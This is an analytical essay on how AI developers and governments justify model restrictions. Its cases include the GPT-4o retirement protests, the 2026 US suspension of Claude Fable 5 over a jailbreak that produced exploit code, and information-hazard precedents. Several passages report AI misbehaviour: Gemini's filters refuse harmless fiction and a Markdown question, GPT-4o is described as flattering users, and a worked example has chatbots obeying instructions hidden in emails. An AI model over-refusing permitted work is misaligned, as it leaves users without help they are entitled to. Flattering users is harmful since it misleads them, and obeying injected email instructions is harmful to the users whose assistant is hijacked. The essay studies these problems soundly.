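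In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 social media posts from the protest. Lai found that some people were attached to the model because they had built it into their work, and others because they had come to regard it as a companion. Their grievances became a collective protest about users' rights largely because OpenAI had taken away their choice of model. The posts came from people who felt strongly enough to write publicly, so they cannot show how a typical ChatGPT user felt, but they are better evidence of what the protesters minded most.

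OpenAI said it removed GPT-4o because GPT-5 was better, but that reason did not address either kind of attachment. A person who has spent months learning how to get good marketing copy from one model loses that skill when the model is removed, even if the new one scores higher on every test. For someone who talked to GPT-4o every evening, calling another model "better" may not make sense.

OpenAI tried again to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT in 2026, announcing on 29 January that it would remove the model on 13 February. It said only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that it had used their feedback to make newer models warmer and easier to customise. People protested again, but this time OpenAI kept to its date.

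The January announcement gave users notice, a reason and a usage figure, and the decision lasted, though perhaps not because of the explanation. Most people had moved to newer models during the five extra months, and a protest by 0.1% of users is easier to ignore. That was still a large number of people, since ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users. Some of them also had grounds to doubt that low use was the real reason. Several families had sued OpenAI by then, alleging that conversations with GPT-4o had contributed to a relative's suicide, so a sceptic could suspect that the company was more worried about its legal risk.

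### An unannounced change to Gemini's filters

The Gemini case is the least explained and the least well documented. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) reports that Google tightened the safety filters in its Gemini app in a late August 2026 update. The release notes mentioned only "the latest advances from our models". Users complained that the app had begun refusing fiction involving blood or injury, and one said it had treated a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format, as a security risk.

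According to the article, the app's rating in Google's store fell from 4.66 stars to 3.86 in the reviews that followed. That would be a large drop, but the figure is second-hand, from an app-tracking company, and people may have disliked other parts of the update. The AI Downside, which published the article, is a campaigning website and names no individual author. The article also dates one of its main pieces of evidence to 9 August in one passage and to 9 September, the day after the article came out, in another.

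Even so, the complaints illustrate a drawback of giving no notice. Users had to work out from scattered refusals whether Google had changed a rule, introduced a fault or done nothing. Some concluded that the filters reacted to single words regardless of context. If Google had a good reason, such as a new way of using fiction to get dangerous answers, these users could not have known it. They also could not tell whether to rewrite their prompts, wait for a fix or stop using the product.

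### What the five cases have in common

| Case | Notice and reasons | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's images of people, 2024 | Notice at once, technical reasons the next day | Alphabet's shares fell by more than 4 percent, mainly over the fault itself | Feature began to return after six months |
| GPT-4o rollback, 2025 | A general account within days, then a detailed one | Little demand for the flattering version | OpenAI did not bring the update back |
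| GPT-4o retirement, 2025 and 2026 | No warning the first time, about two weeks the second | Organised protest both times | Reversed within about a day, then completed on schedule |
| Hidden Fable 5 limit, 2026 | Disclosed in a long document but invisible in use | Strong criticism from researchers and developers | Secrecy dropped in a day, restriction kept |
| Gemini's filters, 2026 | Release notes that did not mention filters | Complaints and a reported fall in ratings | Users were still complaining in September |

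Companies quickly reversed two decisions, the hidden limit and the first removal of GPT-4o. In both cases, people discovered a loss that the company had not prepared them for. But the decisions that held also took away less of what people wanted. Few users missed inaccurate pictures of soldiers or a chatbot that praised everything they wrote. These cases therefore fit the view that outcomes matter most almost as well as the view that reasons matter.

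The Fable case is more informative than the others because the restriction became visible but stayed in place. Lambert and the LessWrong reviewer responded better to the visible version, while Willison and The Batch continued to object to the limit itself. Nobody surveyed users before and after the change, so there is no way to know how many held each view.

### Warning and choice

An explanation does not restore a tool or companion that someone has lost. The owner of a small firm whose product depends on one model may fully accept the reason for its withdrawal and still have to rebuild the product. Warning lets her do some of this work in advance. She can run the old and new models side by side, find the prompts that no longer work, and tell her clients about a delay before they discover it.

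Advance warning is less useful to someone who is losing a companion, because there may be nothing to rebuild. It still lets the person save old conversations and say goodbye, which users who opened ChatGPT on the day GPT-5 launched could not do.

Users lose less when they have a choice of models. OpenAI calmed the first protest by giving GPT-4o back to subscribers, without having to convince them that GPT-5 was better. Fable's users also had a choice because Opus 4.8 remained available on the same terms as before, as noted in the LessWrong review. Anyone who disliked Fable's filters was no worse off than the week before. They may still have felt worse off, because people tend to compare a restricted model with the unrestricted one they have read about.

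Keeping an old model running takes money and computer chips, so a developer cannot do it indefinitely for every model that somebody likes. It also makes no sense to offer users a choice or advance warning when the model itself is dangerous. If OpenAI had given two weeks' notice before rolling back the flattering version of GPT-4o, it would have spent that time giving people answers it already considered harmful.

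## The 2026 order to suspend Claude Fable 5, and public opinion

Anthropic could not warn customers before withdrawing Fable 5 because the US government gave it only a few hours' notice. On Friday 12 June 2026, three days after the model's release, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. By 10 p.m. it had switched off Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, for all customers worldwide. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

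The controls lasted 18 days. Lutnick gave no factual reason for them in his letter, but other people soon gave several conflicting ones.

### The letter and the reasons that followed

Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's employees. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and kept the requirement in force "until further notice". HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* lists the laws he cited and the website where Anthropic could apply for a licence. The company therefore knew what it had to do and under which law, but Lutnick did not say in the letter what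 the danger was or what would end the order.

On paper, Americans could have kept both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut everyone out.

Officials had said more by phone. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that earlier on Friday the administration told Anthropic to fix a jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's safeguards, or take the models off the market. A source familiar with the company said it had 90 minutes. Cai and Haslett (2026), in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, describe three calls in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the jailbreak was specific and less dangerous than a general one.

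That evening Anthropic said publicly that it believed the reason for the order was one narrow jailbreak, which consisted of asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It said the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of the jailbreak.

The next day, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the government's side in a post on X. He wrote that Amodei had dismissed the jailbreak and refused to fix it, according to Albergotti's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026). Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that a source close to Anthropic denied that Amodei had refused.

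| Date | Who gave the reason | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June, by letter | Lutnick | Export laws, including one on foreign military intelligence, but no facts |
| 12 June, by telephone | Several senior officials | A jailbreak that Anthropic had to fix |
| 12 June, in a public statement | Anthropic, from what it had heard | The same jailbreak, which it considered narrow and minor |
| 13 June, on X | Sacks | The jailbreak, and Amodei's refusal to fix it |
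| 13 June, in the press | An unnamed source | Suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos |
| 15 June, in the press | Unnamed officials | Anthropic had not taken the government's concerns seriously |
| July, before Congress | Jeffrey Kessler, head of the export control bureau | The government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model |

These reasons call for different remedies. A better filter might deal with the jailbreak, but it would not stop a Chinese group that already had access to Mythos through somebody else's account. Anthropic said nobody had raised Chinese access with it during the talks. Technical changes would not address the company's manners either, and one source told Axios that the answer might be an "attitude fix" after which "everyone feels safe, secure and happy".

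The legal reason did not fit well with the other reasons. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the military-intelligence rule covers only certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, whereas Lutnick's order covered every foreigner. Lutnick also did not identify the military use that worried him. If the real danger was that anyone could trick Fable into helping with a cyberattack, an American criminal was as dangerous as a foreign one, yet the order did not apply to Americans.

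### The case for acting fast and saying little

If the jailbreak was as serious as officials believed, every hour Claude Fable 5 stayed online gave attackers more time to find it. Making a general rule would have taken months. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the Commerce Department can instead send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. The department had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China.

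Officials also said they had tried persuasion. One told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", a remark repeated in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that officials had shown the findings to the National Security Agency and felt they had "proof".

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found the bypass, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 11 June. The government had some reason to withhold the details. Publishing the prompts would have given them to attackers before Anthropic could block them, and a company that finds a flaw in a partner's product may hesitate to report the next one if officials name the company. Releasing evidence about a Chinese group, if there was any, might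 have exposed an intelligence source.

But these are arguments for withholding the evidence, and Lutnick also withheld the reason. Sacks told the public within a day that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, so the administration can hardly have thought disclosing it was too dangerous. Adding that sentence to the letter would have taken a minute. American health agencies acted just as urgently when they paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, and they gave their reasons in the same announcement.

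Anthropic disputed that there was an emergency. In its first statement, the company said the flaws Fable had found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Days earlier, Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, but with outside assessment and protection against arbitrary decisions.

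Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later acknowledged that in one case Amazon's researchers had got Fable to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic had left this out on 12 June, which made the finding sound milder. It then tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could produce the same demonstration.

Anthropic had a stake in the dispute, but it also had outside support. A cybersecurity researcher who reviewed the findings said that Amazon's staff had been "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI", according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. More than 80 security executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the controls. But Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and Rozenshtein, who had no access to the evidence, called the facts "murky". A vetted reviewer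 might have settled this disagreement in a few days, since it was about what a known set of prompts could make several available models do.

### Why the order ended

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 back for an approved list of users and for Anthropic's foreign employees, but Fable 5 remained suspended. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Lutnick wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress" and that suitable safeguards were in place, but he did not describe the safeguards, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

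Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. This time he gave some reasons. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also flagged more harmless programming requests.

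The order may not have failed, since officials demanded a fix and got one. But Lutnick never published a condition for ending the order, so nobody outside the talks can tell whether Anthropic met the government's terms or the government gave way. According to press reports during the standoff, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass. Judged by that demand, the government gave way, because Anthropic and many other experts think such guardrails are currently impossible.

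The lack of stated reasons led to challenges, but these did not end the order. On 18 June, two House Democrats and two House Republicans sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked about the order's factual basis and the tests behind it, whether other models had the same ability, and what would have to happen before the department lifted the controls. On 23 June a customer, Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Critics kept objecting after Sacks's explanation, which suggests that a fuller letter would not have persuaded them either.

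The order's weak grounds are a better explanation. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", and a judge might eventually have agreed. Officials had already heard Anthropic's comparison with other models when they sent the letter, and it had not persuaded them. The new evidence came from the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre, which examined Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers agreed that both the old and new versions were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic reported their opinion accurately, Lutnick would have struggled to keep the order in place much longer.

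The harm from the order also grew every day. Companies and allied governments had been using Mythos to find flaws in important systems, and CEPA, a policy institute, argued that the order hurt the defenders. In Europe, the order strengthened calls for home-grown AI. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, called the episode a "wake-up call". Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. The way access returned fits this. Lutnick first restored the model with fewer safeguards, to organisations he trusted, where its absence did the most damage to security.

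Politics probably explains more about how the order began. The administration had been in a dispute with Anthropic since early 2026 over the military use of its models, and had already labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Sacks denied that this dispute was connected to the order, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order and called it proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. The National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency controls before Fable's release, after Anthropic gave Mythos to a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. But a government that only wanted to punish Anthropic had little reason to let its products return shortly before the company sold shares to the public. The administration had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so its caution extended beyond Anthropic.

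Cost and a repair that let both sides claim success fit the timing best, and the weak grounds made the repair easier for the government to accept. One case isn't enough to separate these causes with much confidence. The missing reasons affected how people interpreted the order more than they affected the timing. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who had criticised Anthropic's hidden restriction days before, wrote that he couldn't tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". A factual reason in the letter would at least have given him something to check the second possibility against.

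Compliance, meanwhile, was complete. Anthropic obeyed within five hours and went further than the order required, so the government obtained obedience without persuading anybody.

The effect on later cooperation is less clear. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary review process Trump set up on 2 June. That may make them cooperate, but Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that laboratories would tell the government less about their models.

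### When the law requires reasons

A US agency normally has to explain its decisions. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, courts can overturn decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious", and in *State Farm* (1983) the Supreme Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation. Judges consider the reasons the agency gave when it acted, so its lawyers can't replace them with better ones in court. Judges can also reject a false reason. In 2019 the Supreme Court refused to accept the Commerce Department's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because it seemed contrived.

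The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's main provisions on rulemaking and judicial review. Lutnick could therefore leave the facts out of his letter without breaking the rule that binds most other agencies. The four House members suggested that a separate part of the export law required public notice and consultation between departments before the government could treat the models as a controlled emerging technology. Kessler said this kind of letter did not need interagency review.

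Oddly, the exemption means that a company that applies for a licence is owed more of an explanation than one that receives an unexpected order. If Anthropic had applied and the department had intended to refuse, the export regulations would have required the department to give the legal basis and, as far as national security allowed, the specific considerations behind the refusal.

Challengers could still argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. The Harvard Law Review essay focuses on the word "export". Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if the technology is "released" to that person. Fable's users receive answers but never see the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could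 reply that rivals can extract some of the technology by training their own models on enough of Fable's answers. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that the existing law did not clearly cover it.

EU law is stricter. Under the 2019 regulation on market surveillance, an authority that orders a company to withdraw a product must state the exact grounds and tell the company how to appeal. It must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before it acts, but in urgent cases it can act first and hear the company afterwards. The AI Act gives the same protections to providers of general-purpose models such as Fable. A European official with Amazon's findings could still have acted on a Friday evening, but would have had to state the grounds in writing.

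These protections belong to the company. Unlike the owners of a recalled product, its customers don't automatically learn the grounds for the order. The Digital Services Act's requirement to give a statement of reasons doesn't help them either, because a developer that switches off a model for everybody hasn't acted against anyone's content. A small firm in Lyon that lost access to Fable in June would have had no right under that law to an explanation from Anthropic or the US government.

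### What Americans thought that week

The polling company Verasight surveyed 1,690 American adults on 18 and 19 June, while both models were offline (*June 2026 AI Survey*, 2026). The margin of error is 2.8 percentage points.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Should AI companies have to publish safety test results for their most powerful systems? | 89% in favour |
| Should outside evaluators have to review those systems before release? | 89% in favour |
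| Should the federal government be able to block a system "found to pose a risk"? | 81% in favour |
| Whom do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe? | Government 30%, Anthropic 14%, not familiar enough to say 56% |
| Who should generally have the final say in safety disputes? | Government 49%, AI companies 15%, not sure 35% |
| Whom do AI companies' own proposals for regulation mainly serve? | The companies 43%, the public 9%, both equally 15%, not sure 33% |

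The government had ample perceived legitimacy, even though its order gave no factual reason. Among people with an opinion on the model's safety, about two thirds trusted the government more than the developer. Some of them may mainly have distrusted the developer, since so many people considered AI companies self-serving. That suspicion also makes it harder for a developer to justify its own pauses, although Verasight asked about proposals for regulation, not pauses.

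Most respondents had nothing at stake, since only about 9 percent had used any Claude model in the previous month, and even fewer can have relied on Fable, which had been available for three days. Their views are evidence of how the general public reacts to such an order, but not of whether people who lose a tool will accept the order.

Verasight asked whether people wanted disclosure, but did not test whether disclosure changed their opinion of a decision. Their enthusiasm for openness therefore doesn't show that they would accept a decision more readily if developers published their reasons. Someone may want to see test results because she distrusts the company, and reading them may confirm her suspicions. Openness can also raise trust in an authority without making people follow its advice, as in the vaccine experiment. And people are poor at predicting their own behaviour, as the European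 recall survey showed.

The wording of the questions also inflates the agreement. Respondents could only support or oppose publication, with no option for people who had never thought about it. When Verasight offered an option for people without an opinion, in the question about the model's safety, more than half chose it. The publication question also did not mention that publishing test results might have drawbacks, such as delaying a product or helping somebody misuse it.

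The 81 percent who backed a power to block risky systems were not endorsing the June order either. They were asked about a system already "found to pose a risk", and Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether Claude Fable 5 had been properly found to pose one.

Verasight could have tested the effect of reasons, because the same survey included a randomised experiment on another subject. It told half the respondents that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed transferring half of AI companies' stock to a public fund, and the other half only that "a Senator" had. Support was 64 percent with the name and 69 percent without it. For the Fable order, Verasight could have told one half that the government had suspended the model, given the other half the same sentence with Sacks's explanation added, and asked both whether the decision was acceptable. The difference between their answers would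 have measured the explanation's effect, at least among people who had lost nothing from the suspension.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

An older case shows how users behave when an authority does explain itself. In late March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data and published its reasons. It said OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and did not check users' ages. In response, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy.

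In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. In the first two working days after Italy banned ChatGPT, the Italians' output fell by about half relative to the others. It then recovered, although ChatGPT was still officially unavailable.

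To see whether people were getting round the block, Kreitmeir and Raschky looked at Google searches and at the use of Tor, software that hides a person's location. They compared Italy with a "synthetic" Italy, a weighted mixture of other countries whose earlier figures had followed Italy's closely. After the ban, interest in such tools rose significantly above that of the synthetic Italy. The data don't show whether the programmers who had stopped working were now using Tor. Some may have gone back to writing code without help.

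The reasons were public, specific and fairly easy to understand, yet many Italians apparently circumvented the order within days. That doesn't prove the reasons had no effect, because there was no comparable ban without an explanation, and circumvention might have been higher under one. The kind of reason may also have mattered. The authority was protecting users from what OpenAI did with their data, a risk that a programmer with a deadline could decide to accept for himself. He might have hesitated more if the authority had said that ChatGPT was putting security holes in his code.

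Publishing the reasons helped more in the dealings between the authority and OpenAI. In April the authority listed what the company had to do, including giving people clearer information, letting them object to the use of their data and adding an age check. It gave OpenAI until the end of the month to do most of this. OpenAI made changes and restored access on 28 April. Outsiders could compare the changes with the list, but nobody could make such a comparison when Fable came back.

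The two shutdowns also differed in how easily users could get around them. Italians could still use ChatGPT by appearing to connect from another country, such as France, where it was still running. This would not have worked for Fable in June 2026, because Anthropic had turned it off everywhere.

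## When the reasons are themselves hazardous

The officials who suspended Fable 5 had one good argument for withholding their evidence. The prompts that bypassed the model's safeguards would have helped attackers as well as sceptics. Any developer that holds back a model because of what it can do faces the same difficulty, since a precise description of a danger is easier to check than a vague one but may also be more useful to attackers.

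### What a reason can give away

Bostrom classifies information hazards partly by the kind of information that spreads. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the blueprint of a bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person could develop alone. An attention hazard comes from pointing to something already public, since someone who wants to do harm has many options and may not know which would work best.

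Explaining a restriction can be hazardous just because it reveals that a capability exists. If a developer says it is withholding a model because the model finds unknown flaws in well-defended software, rivals and hostile governments learn that such a model is possible, which gives them a reason to fund one. A more specific reason also tells people where to look. If a company says it has blocked questions about one brand of hospital pump, it points criminals to that brand, even if every fact about the pump is in a public manual.

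Explaining how a safeguard decides can help people get past it. If people are told that a filter blocks any email containing the word "password", they can get past it by leaving the word out. Anthropic made a similar point about Fable 5, saying that users can probe a visible safeguard.

A reason may also reveal a weakness that hasn't been fixed. In August 2026, OpenAI could fairly safely admit the gaps in its earlier monitoring because it had since tightened it. A few weeks earlier, an intruder could have learned from the same admission where the monitoring was missing.

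Withholding reasons can also reveal information. Bostrom points out that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable. He gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. Even a sincere warning can suggest harmful ideas. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) cites research suggesting that American worries about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme.

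How much harm a detail does depends on who is likely to read it. Lewis and his co-authors argue that if the only plausible attackers are a few sophisticated states, publishing something easy to discover does little harm, because those states probably know it already. If there are many unskilled attackers, publishing even an easy discovery may give them something they would never have found themselves. Software attacks often involve many unskilled attackers, since one person with a laptop can carry them out.

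### The bird flu papers

In autumn 2011, the scientists Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin were trying to publish papers on H5N1 bird flu in *Science* and *Nature*. The virus had killed about 60 percent of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Both teams had made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for humans. Fouchier had described his version as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*.

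The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent expert panel with only advisory power, what the journals should do. In December its 23 members voted unanimously for publishing the general finding without the methods, according to Holtcamp's *One Study, Two Paths* (2012). They explained their reasons in *Science* the following month, in an article reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Official Statements* (2013). They wanted governments to know that H5N1 could adapt to mammals and to prepare for it, but judged that full publication would do more harm than good because the details might help somebody make a similar virus on purpose.

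This was a clear reason, but outsiders could not check it, because the supporting evidence was in the papers the board wanted to cut. The journals agreed to the cuts, though *Science* did so on condition that the government write a plan for giving the missing parts to scientists who needed them. Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers also paused similar experiments for 60 days, and later extended the pause. Others were angry. Ron Atlas, a biologist who had helped write an influential report on research that could be misused, told Holtcamp that one discussion in New York was "as hostile a meeting as I can ever recall".

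In February 2012 the World Health Organization gathered 22 people in Geneva to read the full and shortened papers under tight security. They concluded that cutting the papers would not work, because nobody had a practical way to send the missing parts to health laboratories around the world and keep them confidential. Some participants added that knowledgeable scientists could work out what was missing, since the methods were not new.

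On 30 March the board changed its advice. It recommended publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full by a unanimous vote, and the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6, after some scientific corrections. The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) and later comments by those involved point to several causes:

- **The danger looked smaller.** The authors had clarified their results, and most members no longer thought that the papers described a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The editor of *Science* said that none of the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air had died of it.
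- **The benefit looked larger.** New information suggested that the findings could help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses.
- **Secrecy threatened cooperation.** Members worried that other countries would think the United States was keeping useful health information to itself.
- **Partial secrecy had proved impractical.** Ken Berns, a member of the board, told Holtcamp that "they couldn't make redaction work" because no agency would take on the job of distributing the details.

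The six who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper had read the same text and heard the same briefings as those who voted for it. They believed that the paper would help somebody misuse the research in the near future, and that existing surveillance was too weak to benefit much from it. Publishing all the evidence might not have ended the argument, because people with full access to it disagreed about what it showed.

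Reactions to the reversal mostly followed what people had wanted. Kawaoka's team was pleased and *Science* praised the board for reconsidering, according to CIDRAP News' *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* (2012). Richard Ebright, a microbiologist who thought that nobody should have done the experiments, still called for outside control of such research. The board's second explanation also mentioned new evidence about the benefits without describing it, and some of the board's information came from a classified briefing.

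The first decision lasted just over three months. The lack of a distribution system seems to have mattered at least as much as public anger, because without one, keeping the methods from terrorists also kept them from the health officials who were supposed to use them.

### A patch before the explanation

Early in 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky accidentally found a flaw in the domain name system (DNS), which translates a website's name into the numerical address of the computer that hosts it. An attacker could use the flaw to send people who typed in their bank's address to a convincing fake site. Because the flaw was in the design of DNS, it affected software from many companies.

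On 31 March Kaminsky met engineers from the main suppliers at Microsoft's offices. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008), some had boarded planes without knowing what the problem was. They agreed on a partial fix that would also disguise the flaw, since attackers often study a fix to find the flaw it repairs. The companies released it together on 8 July. An announcement reproduced by Securosis (2008) urged businesses to update their networks immediately. Kaminsky told the public roughly what could go wrong, but planned to keep the technical explanation secret until a conference in early August. He asked other researchers not to speculate until then.

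Administrators had therefore been told that the flaw was serious, but could not judge that for themselves. Changing DNS software can disrupt a whole organisation, and this fix did not work properly with some corporate firewalls. Many complained that while the details were withheld, they could not judge whether the fix was worth the disruption.

Some security experts suspected a publicity stunt. Thomas Ptacek of Matasano Security publicly doubted that there was much to the announcement. Dino Dai Zovi, another researcher, thought so much attention and so little detail looked like the work of "someone with a vested interest". The timing was also ideal for promoting Kaminsky's conference talk. Kaminsky admitted to McMillan (2008), in *Hackers gang up on Kaminsky over DNS*, that he was breaking the rules by boasting about an attack without giving others enough information to work it out.

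On 9 July he explained the flaw to Ptacek and Dai Zovi by telephone, and both changed their minds. "He has the goods," Ptacek said, and withdrew his criticism. People who had not been on the call still could not check the flaw, but they could see that a prominent critic had reversed himself within a day. David Dagon, a Georgia Tech researcher who also knew the details, offered an argument that anyone could follow. He said it was not feasible that all the world's suppliers had released a fix in unison for no reason.

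The private briefing also helped end the secret. On 21 July Halvar Flake, a German researcher who believed that public speculation would help people understand the threat, published a roughly correct guess after reading some basic material, including a Wikipedia article. Matasano then posted a detailed explanation by mistake and took it down, but copies had already spread. DNS-OARC's timeline shows working attack code two days later. By 30 July there were reports of an attack on an AT&T server.

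The secret lasted 16 weeks from the March meeting, but only 13 days from the public announcement. In *The DNS Vulnerability*, Schneier was surprised that it lasted that long, because too many people knew, and he assumed that criminals had learned it before the public did. Still, the first 14 weeks gave suppliers time to build a fix before most attackers knew to look for a flaw.

It is hard to tell how well people complied without the full reason. Kaminsky ran a website where people could test their systems. Vamosi (2008), in *Kaminsky (finally) provides DNS flaw details*, reports that 86 percent of the systems tested between 8 and 13 July were vulnerable, compared with 52 percent on 24 July. But the second figure comes from three days after the leak, so some administrators had probably hurried because they knew what the flaw was, or because attack code was circulating. People who test their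 systems are also likely to be more careful than average.

Kaminsky gave his full explanation in August, but some colleagues still resented the publicity. That day, a group of security researchers gave him a mock award for "most overhyped bug". His critics had accepted, based on the evidence, that the flaw was real, but some still doubted that he disliked the attention.

### A rule for each further detail

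A decision-maker seldom has to choose between telling everything and telling nothing. The choice is usually whether to add one more detail, and a simple rule covers it: publish the detail only if the expected gain in acceptance and defence exceeds the expected harm from misuse. In symbols, publish if

A + D > p × H

where A is the value of the extra acceptance, D is the value of the extra protection that defenders get, p is the amount by which the detail raises the chance of an attack, and H is the damage the attack would do. Only the increase in the chance counts. If attackers already know something, publishing it adds almost nothing to p.

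For example, the company that switched off its chatbot's email replies has made its own customers safe, but rival chatbots still read email and may obey instructions that strangers hide in it. All the numbers below are invented. An attack on the rivals' customers would do $10 million of damage today, and $500,000 once most of the rivals install a fix.

| Further detail | Gain in acceptance | Gain in defence | Added chance of attack | Expected harm before the fix | Expected harm after the fix |
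|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers can hide instructions in emails | $200,000 | $100,000 | 1% | $100,000 | $5,000 |
| The kind of email that works best | $50,000 | $150,000 | 4% | $400,000 | $20,000 |
| The 18 test emails that fooled the chatbot | $20,000 | $30,000 | 15% | $1,500,000 | $75,000 |

The company should disclose the general danger at once, because the expected gain of $300,000 exceeds the expected harm of $100,000. It should keep the kind of email secret for now, because disclosing it would gain $200,000 but cause an expected $400,000 of harm. The finer detail would persuade fewer additional customers, since most would never read it, and would help attackers more.

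After the fix, disclosing the kind of email becomes worthwhile. This detail is now less useful to defenders, but the $50,000 gain in acceptance alone exceeds the $20,000 of expected harm. The 18 emails should stay secret a while longer, because publishing them could still do $75,000 of expected harm to people who have not installed the fix, and the gains are $50,000 at most.

The weak point in this calculation is p, the added chance of attack, which nobody can measure. If disclosing the kind of email raised that chance by 1 percentage point instead of 4, the company should disclose it before the fix, but no expert could confidently say which figure is right. The bird flu board had the same problem. Its majority and minority both weighed benefits against misuse, but they disagreed about the size of nearly everything they weighed.

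Lewis and his colleagues recommend caution when the danger is uncertain, since underestimating it usually does more harm than overestimating it. A company can also publish a secret next month if it waits, but it cannot take back one it published today. Waiting makes more sense when a fix is on its way, as it was in Kaminsky's case, but the bird flu board had no date by which it could expect one.

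For the rule to work, the company must also count everyone's gains and losses, because it benefits from greater acceptance while outsiders suffer most of the harm from an attack. A company that counted only its own interests might publish an alarming detail because it makes the model sound powerful, or hide a harmless one because it makes the staff look careless.

The rule also leads to silence in close cases, because it puts the burden of proof on those who want to publish. The NSABB started from the opposite position, favouring unrestricted publication unless the information could be directly misused to create a serious danger soon, or the risk was so great that no benefit could justify it.

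### What secrecy costs

The strongest objection to withholding details is that doing so can hide the mistake that made them seem dangerous. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not seem to neutralise. They withheld the genetic sequence because there was no known treatment, but this limited the number of laboratories that could try to develop one and made the original claims harder to check. When other laboratories eventually received samples, Lewis and his co-authors write, their results contradicted the claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins, so the stated reason for secrecy was apparently wrong.

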